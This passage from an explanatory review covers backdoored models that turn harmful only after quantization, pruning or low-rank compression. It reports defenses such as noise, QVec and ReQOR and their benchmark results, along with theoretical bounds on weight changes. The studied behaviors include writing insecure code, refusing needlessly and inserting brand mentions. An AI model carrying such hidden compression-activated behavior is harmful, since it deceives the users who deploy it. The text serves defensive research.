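A noise level of 0.001 removed the behavior without visibly harming the model, but a level ten times lower left most of the behavior in place, and one ten times higher ruined the model. The best level also varies between models. For GGUF copies, 0.001 worked best for Qwen2.5-3B, while Llama 3.1 8B needed only 0.0001 and lost noticeable quality at 0.001. Egashira and colleagues found these values by trial and had no way to predict them, and a user can't run such a trial without knowing which behavior to test for.

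Adding noise fails to disable the trigger in some models, whatever the noise level. In *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026) tested a 200-class ResNet-18 classifier whose trigger worked 97.9% of the time at 8 bits. Noise of 0.001 gave the best result but still left the trigger working 28.0% of the time. Noise of 0.01 cut ordinary accuracy from 62.7% to 45.5% and left the trigger working 34.6% of the time. In Hong and colleagues' classifiers, noise the same size as the rounding error left the trigger working about 98% of the time at 8 bits.

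Retraining the whole network on a small part of the training data removed Hong and colleagues' trigger, whose success rate fell to about 11%, close to chance. Retraining only the last layer did not remove the built-in damage. People who download a model to compress it often lack the data and computing power to retrain the whole network.

### Subtracting the rounding error

A method from June 2026, QVec, borrows an idea called task arithmetic. The difference between the weights of two versions of a model often acts like a skill, which developers can add or remove by adding or subtracting that difference. Yang and colleagues treat the rounding error as such a difference, since it turns the harmless model into the harmful one. With W for the original weights and E for the rounding error, QVec rounds

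W − α × E

instead of W, where α is a number the user chooses. For a weight of 0.34, which rounds to 0.3, the error is −0.04. With α = 0.3, the adjusted weight is 0.34 + 0.012 = 0.352, which rounds to 0.4. A weight of 0.32 becomes 0.326 and still rounds to 0.3. QVec therefore rounds the weights nearest to the edges of their cells in the opposite direction. If weights are spread evenly in their cells, α = 0.3 changes about 23% of them (1 − 1 ÷ 1.3). Each changed weight ends up further from its original value than with plain rounding, so some loss of quality is likely.

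In Yang and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2B, QVec cut mentions of McDonald's from between 80% and 93% to 0.07%, the same as the original model. The MMLU score fell by about one point in two formats and by seven in NF4, from 38.9% to 31.9%. QVec was less effective against needless refusals, which fell in FP4 from 60.7% to 10.3%, compared with 3.7% with added noise and 2.4% for the original model. It did better than noise on insecure code, raising StarCoder-1B's share of secure code from between 2.7% and 4.7% to between 77% and 90%.

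Some 4-bit image classifiers kept part of the behavior, and their triggers still worked between 8% and 18% of the time in several settings. In one case, no value of α met the accuracy requirement, so the method left the model unchanged.

Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, object that QVec's users must choose α by measuring how often the attack succeeds, which assumes they already know what the attack does. Yang and colleagues' procedure does pick the α that leaves the lowest attack success rate. Seo and colleagues fixed α at 0.3 and compared several defenses on four language models, using models built to misbehave from three earlier studies and from Zhan and colleagues. For the models from the three earlier studies, the table shows the highest misbehavior rate left by each defense, with every rate averaged over three formats. For Zhan and colleagues' models, it shows the average rate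 left.

| Defense | Highest rate left, first group (%) | Change in MMLU (points) | Average rate left, Zhan and colleagues' models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 68.2 |
| Noise of 0.001 | 10.9 | −2.7 to +0.7 | 58.7 |
| QVec | 6.2 | −11.4 to −4.9 | 65.6 |
| QuantGuard | 63.0 | −0.3 to +1.4 | 69.4 |
| ReQOR, full version | 11.3 | +0.9 to +3.2 | 0.3 |
| ReQOR, small version | 11.8 | +0.5 to +2.3 | 6.9 |

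QVec suppressed the first group best but reduced accuracy the most. QVec and noise did almost nothing against models that rely on very large weights. QuantGuard, which learns a new rounding direction for each weight, also failed against these models. A likely reason is that all three methods leave the large weights in place, so the step size stays too coarse for the neighboring weights.

ReQOR is Seo and colleagues' own method, so an independent test would be better evidence of its lead. It runs 50 harmless prompts through the model and records how each rounded layer's output differs from the full-precision layer's output on the same input. It then stores a correction that removes the main differences. The correction restores part of what rounding removed, which explains the higher MMLU scores. The small version raised average memory use from 2.81 to 2.90 gigabytes, and the full version raised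 it to 4.90, half of what the uncompressed models need. Seo and colleagues did not test models built so that these differences don't appear on harmless prompts.

Defenses against the pruning version are less developed. Wanda and SparseGPT rely on sample text when pruning. Replacing that text with harmful requests and refusals cut the harmful compliance of copies pruned with SparseGPT from 36–89% to under 4% and lowered general benchmark scores by three to four points, but it had little effect on copies pruned with Wanda. Retraining the pruned Qwen2.5-7B on safety examples removed the behavior within five steps, but retraining on ordinary examples did not. Egashira and colleagues note that safety retraining only helps users who know what kind of misbehavior to correct.

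### Cases outside research

All the harmful copies described in these studies came from models that researchers had built for their own experiments. This is only weak evidence that nobody has released such a model, because finding one requires testing compressed copies, and Egashira and colleagues wrote in 2024 that popular model-sharing platforms did not test them thoroughly.

### How far weights must move to change an answer

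Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, calculated how small a change to a network's weights can be and still change its answer. Suppose the network gives the correct answer with a margin m, and the weights move by a distance d. Let L be the fastest rate at which the network's list of scores can change as the weights move. The scores then change by at most L × d. The margin shrinks most if this change is split evenly between lowering the top score and raising the runner-up, which reduces the margin by √2 × L × d. The answer can therefore change only if

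d ≥ m ÷ (√2 × L)

For the last layer of a network, L is the Euclidean length of the layer's input vector. With a margin of 2 and L = 10, the weights must move a distance of at least 2 ÷ (√2 × 10), or about 0.14, to change the answer. Suppose each of the two scores depends on 1,000 weights, which are rounded with a step size of 0.1. The combined rounding error has a length of about 1.3, nine times the minimum, so it is easily large enough to change the answer if it points in the right direction. But if the errors are random, they typically change the margin by only about 0.4, and would erase a margin of 2 less than once in a million times.

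Evans and Tanner also derive the exact smallest change to a single layer that produces a chosen output, if the later layers can be run in reverse. They checked the formula on a small five-layer network by training one layer at a time to give a wrong answer. Whenever the answer changed, the weights had moved at least as far as the formula required.

They then applied the general bound to a ResNet18 classifier built to misbehave after pruning. For one image with a margin of 2.55, they estimated L at about 564, which gives a minimum distance of 0.0032.

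| Share of weights deleted | Distance moved | Largest possible fall in the margin | Margin after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0020 | 1.61 | 2.55 |
| 12% | 0.0135 | 10.76 | 2.55 |
| 16% | 0.0726 | 57.77 | 1.23 |
| 17% | 0.0914 | 72.87 | −2.83 |

At 10% sparsity, the margin could not have fallen far enough to change the answer. A change became possible in theory at 11% but happened only at 17%, when the weights had moved almost 30 times the minimum distance. The bound can rule out a change at light compression, but it poorly predicts when one will occur.

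Even the "no change" result is not a strict guarantee, because Evans and Tanner estimated L at the original weights, and the network's output could change faster at some point between those and the compressed weights. The calculation also covers only one image, so a user would need to repeat it for every input that matters. The exact formula doesn't apply to the language model Phi-2, so they used an approximation that they describe as a sensitivity analysis, not a formal certificate.

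The same study extended the threat to low-rank approximation, which replaces a weight matrix with one of lower rank (fewer independent components) that takes fewer numbers to store. Reducing the last layer of a VGG16 classifier from rank 10 to rank 8 raised the success rate of a hidden trigger from 10.1% to 96.2%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than a percentage point. The vulnerability can therefore arise whenever compression moves the weights in a predictable direction, not only when it rounds them.

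### Built models and ordinary ones

The experiments show that harmful and harmless weights can lie within one rounding error of each other. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmless original and the harmful copy differed only by that error, yet the share of secure code fell from 100% to 11.3%, which required changing the answers to many prompts at once.

Researchers had to create this closeness. When Egashira and colleagues let the weights of a StarCoder-1b model leave their cells, the gap in code security between the original and its quantized copies fell from at least 53 points to about zero. Hong and colleagues tried two simpler ways to produce a gap, each on 40 classifiers. Adding random noise to the weights led to accuracy losses of at most 13 points after quantization. Ordinary hidden triggers, trained without regard to quantization, worked about equally well before and after it, with differences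 of 7 to 12 points.

Compressing an ordinary model need not make it harmful. Harmful weights may well lie within rounding distance of an ordinary model's weights, since a small change in the right direction can be enough, but rounding would have to move the weights in that direction. Kaya's 4-bit copies of ordinary models shifted far less than the models built to misbehave, some toward harm and some away from it. Seo and colleagues compared models built to misbehave with clean versions of the same models and found that rounding changed the internal activations of the built models more. In the three cases they examined in detail, the built models' differences between rounded and full-precision layers were also concentrated in fewer directions. A user who downloads a suspicious model has no clean version to compare it with.
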